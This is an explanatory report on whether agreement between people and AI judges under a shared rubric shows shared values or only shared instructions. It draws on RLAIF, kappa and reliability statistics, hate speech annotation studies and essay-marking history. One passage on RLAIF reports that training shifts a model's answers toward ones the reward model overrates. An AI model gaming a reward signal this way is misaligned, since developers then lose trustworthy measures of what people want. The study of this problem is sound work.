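# Does agreement under a shared rubric show shared values or only shared instructions?

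## What agreement between graders can and cannot show

A rubric is a written set of criteria for grading an answer, often with score levels or weights. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and developers now use them to grade the output of language models, the AI systems that write text. The grader is sometimes a person, but often it is another language model, called an AI judge, which reads a question, one or more answers and usually a rubric, then gives a score or chooses an answer.

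AI judges are cheap and fast, but for many purposes their verdicts are useful only if they reflect what people want from an answer. Researchers usually check this by having people grade some of the same answers and counting how often they agree with the judge. If agreement is high, researchers tend to conclude that the judge can stand in for human preference. But these people have often used the same rubric as the judge, so their agreement may mean that the judge rewards what people value in an answer, or only that both can follow the same instructions.

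Here, "shared values" refers only to behaviour. Two graders share values if they rank answers alike even without common instructions. The natural evidence for this is unaided preference, which is the choice a person makes between answers when given no criteria. Rubric-following means judging answers by the written criteria, whatever one would have preferred without them.

### Rubrics, AI judges and training on AI feedback

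Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, treat a rubric as a list of criteria, each covering one dimension such as correctness or clarity. The judge scores an answer on every criterion, and a weighted sum turns the scores into one number:

score = (weight 1 × score on criterion 1) + (weight 2 × score on criterion 2) + …

Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and 2 for plain language. An answer that names the drug in plain language but omits the dose earns 7 out of 10. A grader can give that score without believing that the dose matters more than plain language, because whoever wrote the rubric had already chosen the weights. Shan and Shao treat a constitution, a short list of general principles such as helpfulness and honesty, as the same kind of object at a more general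 level. It applies to every prompt, while a rubric may fit a single prompt or subject.

These verdicts have larger consequences once they feed into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and their choices steer the model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) puts an AI judge in their place. In outline:

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt.
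2. An AI judge reads both, along with a description of the task, and picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns from many such choices. It gives every answer a number, and its training pushes the number for the chosen answer above the number for the rejected one.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, which is the model that developers want to improve, so that its answers earn higher numbers. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its starting point.

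If there is a rubric, it usually enters at step 2 and carries over into the later steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe RLAIF statistically as replacing the probability that a person prefers one answer with the probability that an AI does, which leaves open how well the AI's preferences match human judgment.

Researchers answer that question with an agreement figure. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) took earlier findings that language models align closely with human judgment to suggest that AI labels may be a viable substitute for human ones. They defined "AI labeler alignment" as the share of answer pairs on which the AI's choice matches the human choice. In *Lecture 7* of a course on these training methods, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at $1 to $10 or more and that of an AI label at less than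 one cent. Lambert also notes that RLAIF eventually became the default, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

An agreement figure describes the answers available when it was measured. Training then changes the answers, and Liu and colleagues explain that it tends to shift them toward ones the reward model overrates. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured a related effect in document search. They reordered the results of competing search systems with an AI evaluator, then scored the new lists with the same evaluator. On the new lists, people and the evaluator disagreed about which of two systems was better in 18% of comparisons, more than twice the rate for the original lists.

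The same justification is common outside training. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares AI judges with five experts, finds that the judges' agreement with the experts falls within the range of the experts' agreement with each other, and concludes that this supports using the judges at scale. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports that its judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research integrity, three people labelled about a thousand responses using the AI judges' decision rubric, and each pair of people agreed more than 90% of the time. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), a review of social-science studies, found that the most common way to validate a model's measurements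 was to compare them with an existing set of trusted labels, mostly human ones.

### Four ways to count agreement

The studies behind such claims use different statistics:

- Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that graders could achieve beyond chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).
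- Correlation, usually Pearson's r, shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, and takes no notice if one grader is always a point harsher.
- Intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, as opposed to differences between graders and random error.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would give. The correction for chance can be large. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can handle more than two graders.

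Published gaps between percent agreement and kappa may not be due to chance alone, though. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with human preferences. The judge with the highest kappa matched people on 84.9% of pairs but had a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance explains only part of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably account for much of the remaining gap, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa seems to include them.

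Averaging also makes agreement look stronger than it is. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.967 and an intraclass correlation of 0.996. The intraclass correlation is higher mainly because it describes the average of all nine annotators, which is steadier than any one of them. The effect can be much stronger when researchers compare whole systems instead of single answers. Dietz and colleagues cite work on conversational systems in which an automatic measure ranked the systems exactly as people did, while its correlation with human labels on individual items ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.

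None of these statistics identifies the cause of agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters*, a methods paper on kappa, notes that two raters may agree either because they follow a clear procedure or because of chance. Kappa corrects for chance, but it counts agreement from a common procedure the same as agreement from common taste.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link each to a kind of error. Random error makes results vary, which reduces reliability. Systematic error shifts every result in the same direction, which reduces validity, and repeating the grading will not reveal it.

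Qwen 3 8B, a small model and one of the judges in the study by Norman and colleagues, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992. It was also among the judges most biased by position. When every pair was shown in both orders, the share of wins it gave to the first answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly reliable, but its judgments would be worthless. Qwen's results fit a rule of thumb that Lambert repeats from early debates about RLAIF, which holds that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. If that is roughly right, reliability figures will make AI judges look better than they are.

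The classic treatment of this problem comes from psychology. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that reliability and validity both rest on agreement between measurements. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar methods", while validity requires agreement between attempts that use "maximally different methods". Methods can be more or less independent, so reliability and validity form a continuum.

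They worried that a shared method could be mistaken for a shared trait. In one data set they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty and other qualities, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same qualities. Peer ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with peer ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the word-association test. Two different traits measured by the same method were thus more strongly correlated than the same trait measured by two methods. Anyone who had seen only the peer ratings would have missed this problem and thought the measurement was sound.

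A rubric is part of a grading method. When a person and an AI judge apply the same rubric to the same answers, their methods share the feature that matters most here, so their agreement lies towards the reliability end of the continuum. It is not at the very end because a person and a language model differ in many other ways. Campbell and Fiske add that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose. *SciIntBench* aims to detect breaches of stated norms, so its judges need to follow the rubric, and agreement under the rubric is good evidence that they do. A developer who wants a model whose answers people like needs judges to do something other than follow the rubric, so for that developer the rubric is part of the method, not the trait.

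Shared instructions do not always produce agreement. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that two panels had rated under the same instructions, one of three experts and one of five crowdworkers. One AI judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's scores did. Yet both panels were reliable. For coherence, the reliability of the averaged ratings was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Either panel would therefore have passed a reliability check, but whether the judge looks sound or useless depends on which panel is used as the human standard.

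The experts also rated in two rounds and saw their colleagues' first scores before the second. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between rounds. The design cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of this procedure, but the rise suggests that seeing other graders' scores can create agreement that the instructions alone did not.

AI judges can also agree more with each other than with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human-rights cases, found that its three AI judges were more consistent with a pattern the models shared than with the human annotators. A developer can learn little about people from this kind of consensus.

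### A worked example with 100 answer pairs

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. Suppose the unaided preference is known for each of 100 pairs of answers, and the rubric, applied perfectly, picks the preferred answer in 70 of them. A trained human and an AI judge each grade all 100 pairs with the rubric and follow it 95% of the time. Their errors are independent of each other and no more likely on the pairs where the rubric departs from preference.

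The two graders agree when both follow the rubric (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025) and when both slip, because with only two possible answers they give the same wrong one (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025). Total agreement is 90.5%. If each grader picks each answer half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.905 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.81, which most readers would call strong.

The AI judge matches unaided preference on 68% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.36. It matches when it follows the rubric on a pair where the rubric agrees with preference (0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665), or when it misapplies the rubric on a pair where the rubric disagrees with preference (0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015).

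The trained human's verdicts also match unaided preference on 68% of pairs, so the training has made that person as poor a guide to preference as the machine. If both graders followed the rubric perfectly, their agreement would rise from 90.5% to 100%, but their match with preference would rise only from 68% to 70%.

The average also combines two very different rates. The AI judge picks the preferred answer 95% of the time on the 70 pairs where rubric and preference coincide, but 5% of the time on the other 30. Rubric-following and shared preference predict different choices only on those 30 pairs, and a study that never collects unaided preferences can't identify them.

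### Four explanations and what each predicts

High agreement under a rubric can have at least four sources, and more than one may be present at once. The people and the judge may share values, so that they would have picked the same answers without the rubric. They may share only the instructions. They may share surface habits, such as favoring long or polished answers, whatever the rubric asks for. Or the task may have a checkable answer, as a sum does, so that competent graders agree whatever their values. Changing the rubric or the people helps to tell these sources apart.

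| Source of agreement | Both sides lose the rubric | New wording, same meaning | Reversed criteria | Judge compared with people who never saw the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Stays high | Little change | Both sides resist and keep their choices | High |
| Shared instructions | Falls to whatever their unaided preferences have in common | Little change if both read for meaning | Both sides switch, and still agree | Limited by how well the rubric fits preference |
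| Shared surface habits | Stays high | Little change | Verdicts hardly move | High, until the answers match in length and polish |
| Checkable answer | Stays high | Little change | Both still see which answer is correct, and switch only if told to reward errors | High among people able to check |

Removing the rubric isolates the effect of shared instructions, because only that explanation predicts a drop in agreement. A partial version of this test needs no new human grading. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for assessing rubrics, separates a rubric's reliability from its "preference fit", which it tests by comparing how well a judge predicts human choices with and without the rubric. But the removal is never quite complete, because people who have trained on a rubric will remember it, and a language model may have learned similar guidelines from its training text.

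If graders still agree after the shared rubric is removed, three explanations remain, and telling them apart requires different answers or different tasks. To test for surface habits, researchers can match the answers in length and style, or measure how well length predicts the verdict. Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (every correlation was below 0.011), a great improvement on reports from 2023, though they tried only one pairwise rubric. To test whether agreement depends on checkable answers, researchers can compare tasks with and without them. In the same study, the best kappa was 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, and 0.51 on the preferences in MT-Bench. The treatment of ties may explain part of that difference. Even so, a high kappa on mathematics or code is weak evidence about matters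 of taste.

Rewording a rubric tests the more basic question of whether the judge responds to its meaning. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, so that the best level might become 1 instead of 5. The researchers converted the scores back and compared them with the originals, allowing for how much each judge's scores vary when it repeats a grading. The renumbering affected every judge, though some more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues likewise cite evidence that AI judges often rely on their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. If agreement depends on how the levels are numbered, it cannot come from shared values, and the judges are also following the rubric poorly.

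In theory, reversing the rubric gives the sharpest contrast between shared values and shared instructions. If the two graders in the worked example received a rubric with every criterion reversed, and followed it as faithfully as before, they would still agree on 90.5% of pairs, but their match with unaided preference would fall from 68% to 32%. A judge with preferences of its own would resist the reversal, but a judge may also fail to switch because it reads badly. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by clinicians, and kept the answers fixed. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they instead kept the rubric and replaced an answer that met it with one that broke it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of cases,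 so the low rates under reversal may reflect poor reading rather than firm values. The judge was a small, older model, and another small model had written the reversed criteria, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. Testing them would still require the second experiment, because refusal to follow a reversed rubric is evidence of values only if the judge demonstrably notices when the answer changes.

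Comparing a judge with people who never saw the rubric comes closest to what Campbell and Fiske asked for, because it removes the shared text from the human side. The comparison needs a baseline, since people without instructions also disagree with one another. If a judge matches unaided preference on 68% of pairs, that is a poor result when two such people agree on 90%, and about as good as could be expected when they agree on 70%.

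## Hate speech labels: guidelines that create agreement among people

Researchers can measure how much agreement a rubric creates without using an AI judge. They give written criteria to one group of people and not to another, then compare how often people within each group agree with each other. Hate speech suits this test because people differ widely over what is hateful, and because platforms already pay moderators to apply written rules about it.

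*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment with 60 UK crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20, and every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. To focus on hard cases, the researchers used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one.

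| Group | Question | Criteria supplied | Instruction about feelings | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Guidelines | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | Disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
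| Control | Same as the guidelines group | A one-sentence definition | None | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a form of kappa for more than two graders. The percentages make agreement in the first and third groups look stronger than it was. The percentages and kappas together imply that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement in every group, because most labels in each group were the same. Workers who gave their personal view agreed only six or seven percentage points more than chance would predict, compared with about 22 points for those with guidelines.

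### Why the control group matters

The control group is a check on whether the question itself explains the difference, since asking whether a post "meets the criteria" might lead people to look for a common standard instead of consulting their feelings. This group answered that same question, with a definition (a post is hate speech if it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members), and agreed no more than the people who gave personal views. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little instruction tend to fall back on their own views.

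The researchers credit the detailed guidelines with the rise in agreement, but the guidelines group was also told to disregard personal feelings, and the control group was not. The researchers are probably right, since people who set their feelings aside still need some other shared basis for their judgments. A fourth group, given the short definition and that instruction, would have shown whether the instruction alone raised agreement.

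Other experiments suggest that a definition alone does little for agreement. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 354 Americans different definitions of media bias and asked them to rate news articles from 1 to 6. Ratings averaged 3.77 among people who read that linguistic bias meant slanted word choice, and 2.97 among those who read that it meant demeaning labels. Yet even people with the same definition agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.39 across all types of bias and 0.17 for linguistic bias. Longer versions of the same definition raised agreement only slightly. Because the definitions did change people's ratings, low agreement does not show that people ignored their instructions. The choice of definition moved ratings of linguistic bias by 1.1 to 1.5 points in the four language models tested, compared with 0.8 in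 people.

### Did anyone's own view change?

Röttger and colleagues did not measure whether the guidelines changed anyone's mind. Each worker saw only one set of instructions, and nobody in the guidelines group gave a personal opinion. The researchers report agreement within each group, but not how often the guidelines group's labels matched the first group's personal views. That figure would correspond to the 68% match with unaided preference in the worked example above.

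An earlier German study comes closer to testing a change of opinion. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues showed 56 people 20 tweets about the refugee crisis. They gave 25 of the people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct and the other 31 no definition. Everyone answered whether each tweet was hate speech and, separately, whether Twitter should ban it. Those given the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, and those without it 17.6%. The group with the definition answered the two questions differently in only 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues conclude that people in this group partly aligned their own opinion with the definition.

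People may instead have taken the question about banning as a question about Twitter's rules, since the definition came from those rules and began by stating what users may not do. In that case they were still applying the text, and their opinions may not have changed. Either way, the definition did not consistently improve agreement, and alpha stayed between 0.18 and 0.29 for every question in both groups. It also did little to change which tweets people singled out. The share of people calling a tweet hate speech under the definition correlated at 0.895 with the share doing so on personal opinion alone. A rubric can thus fit a group's average opinion quite well while individuals in the group still disagree.

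### Descriptive and prescriptive labelling

Röttger and colleagues use their experiment to illustrate two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive labelling, researchers encourage annotators to give their own views, which produces a detailed survey of opinion. In prescriptive labelling, researchers discourage personal views and ask annotators to apply the one belief set out in the guidelines. They argue that researchers had built most earlier datasets without deliberately choosing either approach, so the labels captured neither a clear range of opinion nor a consistent rule. One example is the dataset from which they drew their 200 posts. Its annotators had a brief definition of hate speech that still relied on subjective criteria such as the poster's perceived intent.

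They argue that the choice between the two approaches should depend on what the labels are for, and that neither is better in itself. Descriptive labels can reveal differences between groups. Earlier studies of this kind found, for example, that annotators who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But such labels need many annotators per post to represent a population, and it is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless answer. Prescriptive labels suit a company that wants a model to apply its content policy consistently. They also make the chosen belief visible, so outsiders can read the guidelines and object. However, it is difficult to write guidelines that cover the material and to decide whose belief they should express.

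The same kappa therefore means different things under the two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, disagreement is a fault to fix, because either an annotator misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. In descriptive labelling, low agreement may accurately reflect a divided public. *ParsHate* (2026) took the prescriptive approach and treated agreement as a quality target. Three native speakers labelled each of its 10,000 Persian tweets under detailed guidelines. Their kappa of 0.69 for hate speech is good evidence that they could apply the guidelines, but it does not estimate how far Persian speakers agree about hate.

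### When following the policy is the aim

The best reply to the worry that agreement under a rubric shows only shared instructions follows from this distinction. An institution that wants people or machines to apply its written policy needs them to share instructions. A moderator who removes posts according to personal taste is doing the job badly, even if many people share that taste.

Large platforms largely work this way. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a moderation model from the company Zentropi, explains that frontline moderators mostly have no discretion. Policy teams write rules that leave as little as possible to individual judgment, so that hundreds or thousands of reviewers reach the same decision. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues, 2022), a legal psychology study, suggests why written rules can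 do this. People across 15 field sites tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit. When participants in a two-player game had a reason to coordinate but could not communicate, they kept even closer to the literal text. Hannikainen and colleagues argue that people who disagree about a rule's moral purpose can still converge on its wording. On this account, a detailed rubric produces agreement because people can follow its wording without sharing values.

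Chakrabarti and colleagues trained their model on policies that contradict one another, so that the same post might break one policy and comply with the next. To do well, the model's answers had to depend on the policy it was given, not just on what hate speech usually looks like. The policies had to give clear answers, but they did not have to be wise. In hate speech tests using posts and policies held back from training, the model scored 91% on a measure that combines missed violations and false alarms. Agreement between such a model and human moderators would not be evidence of shared values, because its makers designed the training to prevent it from learning any consistent set of values.

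The reply has limits, because people can agree on a label without having used the guidelines to reach it. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of annotators judge whether 200 sentences from news articles were subjective or objective. One pair chose a label directly, and reported relying less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria as the work went on. The other pair had to name which of 12 guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers then converted those choices into labels. The second pair's agreement (alpha) was 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels in two batches of sentences, but only 0.29 and 0.39 for the guidelines. The study had only four annotators, and some disagreement is natural when several guidelines fit one sentence. Still, an institution that wants annotators to apply its policy would need to check their reasons as well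 as their labels.

Written policies also have gaps. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. Meta's moderation model LlamaGuard 3 works from a policy against content that demeans or dehumanizes people for characteristics such as race. The policy does not directly address reclaimed slurs, but Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading would not cover their use among group members. They tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities, and none reliably agreed with the communities' judgment. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The systems date from around 2024, so newer models may have different error rates. The same gap would affect human moderators,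 who could agree closely on a literal reading and still remove speech that the policy was meant to protect.

Finally, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, points out that prescriptive labelling moves personal values from the annotators to whoever writes the guidelines, rather than removing them. High agreement does not show whether an institution has written the right policy.

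### Listing features and judging violations

Even when people work from the same criteria, the verdict can depend on whether they apply the rule themselves or only report the facts it mentions. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's dog policy and guidelines for online comments. Each rule named three features, any one of which violated it. The dog policy, for instance, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking.

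For each rule, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and divided crowd workers between two main conditions:

- Some workers recorded whether each of the three features was present, without knowing the rule. If a worker marked any feature as present, the researchers counted a violation.
- Other workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified the decision.

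Twenty workers labelled each item in each condition. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first kind of label "descriptive" and the second "normative". This report calls them "feature labels" and "rule judgments" instead, because Röttger and colleagues use "descriptive" to mean something different.

The two methods should in principle give the same answer, but feature labels produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 37.8% of individual meal items and 3.5% of individual comments. The way the researchers combined the features might explain part of the gap, since a single doubtful "yes" out of three is enough to create a violation. It can't explain all of it, because for 11 of the 12 features, workers who knew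 the rule were also less likely to mark the feature itself as present.

Workers' feature labels still differed from the rule judgments when they were told the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. In a smaller check, the order of the questions made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation, because a mistake could harm someone. However, Balagopalan says in an MIT News article (2023) that the team did not explicitly test why the gap arises.

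The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each kind of label, then tested how well they predicted rule judgments on new items. Classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and flagged too many violations. On average, they lost as much accuracy as they would from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding at least half of the training data.

Rubrics that add up an AI judge's scores on separate criteria work like the feature condition. A person and an AI judge could agree on every criterion, and so on the total, even if people who applied the same standard as a whole would have reached a different decision. These rules had no weights, so it is unclear how large that difference would be for a weighted rubric.

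### Yes-or-no labels and crowd workers

Both experiments tested only people, not AI judges. Detailed guidelines can produce strong agreement on posts that otherwise divide people, and asking people for a judgment instead of a list of features can change the outcome under the same rule. Both teams chose material likely to reveal these effects. Röttger and colleagues used contested posts, and Balagopalan and colleagues picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present. Ordinary material has more clear cases, so people would probably agree more without guidelines, and guidelines would increase agreement less.

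Both experiments also asked for yes-or-no answers. Most rubrics for AI answers have several levels or many criteria, which give graders more ways to differ. Even in *ParsHate*, where the annotators followed detailed guidelines throughout, kappa was 0.69 for whether a tweet was hateful but only 0.51 for implicit hate.

The participants were crowd workers, and professionals may treat written criteria differently. Hannikainen and colleagues found that legal experts were more inclined than laypeople to set aside their own moral view of an act when deciding whether it broke a rule. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, cites earlier work in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both were trained. Balagopalan's team hopes to repeat its experiment with doctors or lawyers. Written criteria can also be tested with essay markers, who are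 trained and use graded scales instead of yes-or-no labels.

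## Essay marking: trained raters and reworded rubrics

Essay marking gives the oldest evidence on how far graders agree without shared criteria. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 people grade the same 300 papers by college freshmen for *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a study for the Educational Testing Service (ETS). The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers wanted to see what differences of opinion appear when nobody controls the grading, so they did not try to make the readers agree.

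Readers could give any of nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. With 53 readers per paper, a few eccentric readers are enough to spread the grades that widely, so the correlation between readers is a better guide to how much they agreed. The median correlation was 0.31, so an AI judge that correlated at 0.31 with one of these readers would have agreed with that reader about as well as another person did.

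More than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to one reader. The rest reflected a substantial core of agreement on the papers' general merit and five "schools of thought" whose members tended to grade alike. The schools differed in whether they gave most weight to ideas, organization, style, mechanics such as spelling, or wording. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so the schools did not simply follow occupation. *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), an earlier ETS study, also found a large area of common judgment among 20 readers. It found three weaker groups as well, but with only 38 essays these could have been due to chance.

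These readers therefore shared some values, in the behavioural sense, but not enough for one person's grade to predict another's well. Averaging several readers' grades gives a more reliable mark. If two readers' grades typically correlate at 0.31, a standard formula implies that the average grade from nine readers would correlate at about 0.80 with the average from another nine. An examination board that could pay nine people to read every essay could get fairly reliable marks without a rubric. Boards instead trained one or two raters to apply a common standard.

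### What training buys and what it may cost

Huot, in *Writing Assessment as a Field of Study*, traces how this happened in the United States. Critics had called essay tests unreliable since at least 1912, and the College Board, which ran college entrance examinations, dropped them in 1941. Many writing tests in the 1950s and 1960s used multiple-choice questions on grammar and usage. A study published in 1966 set out procedures that brought independent raters into acceptable agreement, and essay tests returned. In holistic scoring, the best known of these methods, a trained rater reads an essay once and gives it a single overall mark. Huot stresses that measurement specialists devised it to produce reliable scores, and that no scholars of writing played a major role.

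In *The Validity of Using Holistic Scoring to Evaluate Writing* (1984), the writing researcher Davida Charney argued that agreement among trained raters did not show that they were measuring writing ability. Raters are trained to replace their own standards with a common one and then have to read quickly, so they may agree because they all notice the same superficial features, such as handwriting, length or spelling. Charney's argument combines two of the explanations for agreement set out earlier, shared instructions and shared surface habits. Twenty years later, Gardiner's *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process* (2004) described the continuing criticism that hasty raters let a first impression decide the mark.

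The main reply is that marking is unfair if a pupil's mark depends on which reader happens to pick up the essay. The mark is then partly luck, and the grades in the 1961 study show how much a pupil could gain or lose by it. Williamson quotes a 1951 statement of this view, that a worthwhile test must measure "consistently and dependably". On this view, reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient.

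The history of testing supports the reply. When examiners could not mark essays reliably, they replaced them with tests that contained no writing. Reliable marking made it possible to test writing directly again, so training probably made the examination as a whole more valid, even if it narrowed what each rater looked for. But the reply leaves Charney's question open, because marking can be fair between pupils even when the standard they all face is a poor one.

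### Changing the rater and changing the rubric

The same question is easier to test with AI judges, since researchers can change their instructions at will. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from both people and an AI judge, who each rated every text holistically and on separate criteria. Comparing people with the AI judge under the same type of rubric shows the effect of changing the rater, while the difference between one rater's holistic and criterion scores shows the effect of changing the rubric.

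The essays came from ASAP, a public collection of school essays with holistic marks from trained raters, and from ASAP++, which adds marks on separate criteria. The researchers used one persuasive task and two tasks in which pupils responded to a reading passage. Their other source was InfoBench, a collection of language-model responses to written instructions. For 250 of these responses, three experts gave an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about each requirement in the instruction.

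People and AI judges often use a scale differently, with one group harsher or more reluctant to give extreme marks. The researchers therefore measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the scores. To calculate it, they counted the pairs of texts that two sets of scores put in the same order, subtracted the pairs put in opposite orders, and divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the two rankings put 80% of pairs in the same order.

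Separate criterion scores do not by themselves determine which of two essays is better overall. To compare them with holistic marks, Huynh and colleagues used a rule called Pareto dominance, under which essay A beats essay B only if A scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. If A has better ideas and B is better organized, neither wins. The rule avoids inventing weights for the criteria, but it also leaves out the trade-offs that holistic judgment requires. For InfoBench, the researchers used the share of "yes" answers.

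They then edited the AI judge's criterion rubrics. In one version the judge scored all the criteria in a single request, and in another it scored each one in a separate request. A third version kept the separate requests and added three texts that people had already scored high, medium and low. For essays, it also added guidance from the original marking instructions. On the persuasive task, for example, the judge was to score an essay that seemed unfinished on the work the pupil had completed. The table shows the tau between people and AI judges on the same criteria. The essay figures are averages over 13 sets of criterion scores, five from the persuasive task and four from each reading task.

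| Texts and AI judge | All criteria in one request | One request per criterion | Separate requests, plus examples and any context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Essays, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| InfoBench, GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| InfoBench, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.43 |

Examples and context helped GPT-4o with essays but did nothing for Llama on average. GPT-4o gained most on the persuasive task, where agreement on word choice rose from 0.44 with a single request to 0.55 with all the edits. Separate requests helped Llama with essays and both models with InfoBench, where a judge given all the questions at once answered "yes" to nearly all of them. For GPT-4o on essays, separate requests did significantly better on six of the 13 sets of scores and significantly worse on four.

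Huynh and colleagues suspect that an early impression of a text affects the judge's later answers, and that separate requests prevent this. Becker (2010) cites evidence of a similar effect in human raters, whose scores on one trait of an essay can influence their scores on another.

The original holistic rubrics included between 10 and 18 marked essays as examples. When the researchers cut these to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell from 0.44 to 0.39 on the persuasive task and fell slightly on one reading task, but rose from 0.63 to 0.64 on the other. Only the examples for the two tasks where agreement fell came with explanations of their marks, so the explanations may have mattered more than the number of essays.

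Combining criterion scores by Pareto dominance also lowered agreement. On the persuasive task, GPT-4o's holistic marks had a tau of 0.44 with people's holistic marks, but its combined criterion scores reached only 0.28 with separate requests and 0.40 after all the edits. The rubrics may account for some of the gap. Under the holistic rubric, raters had to disregard errors in spelling and grammar, while ASAP++ had a separate criterion for them.

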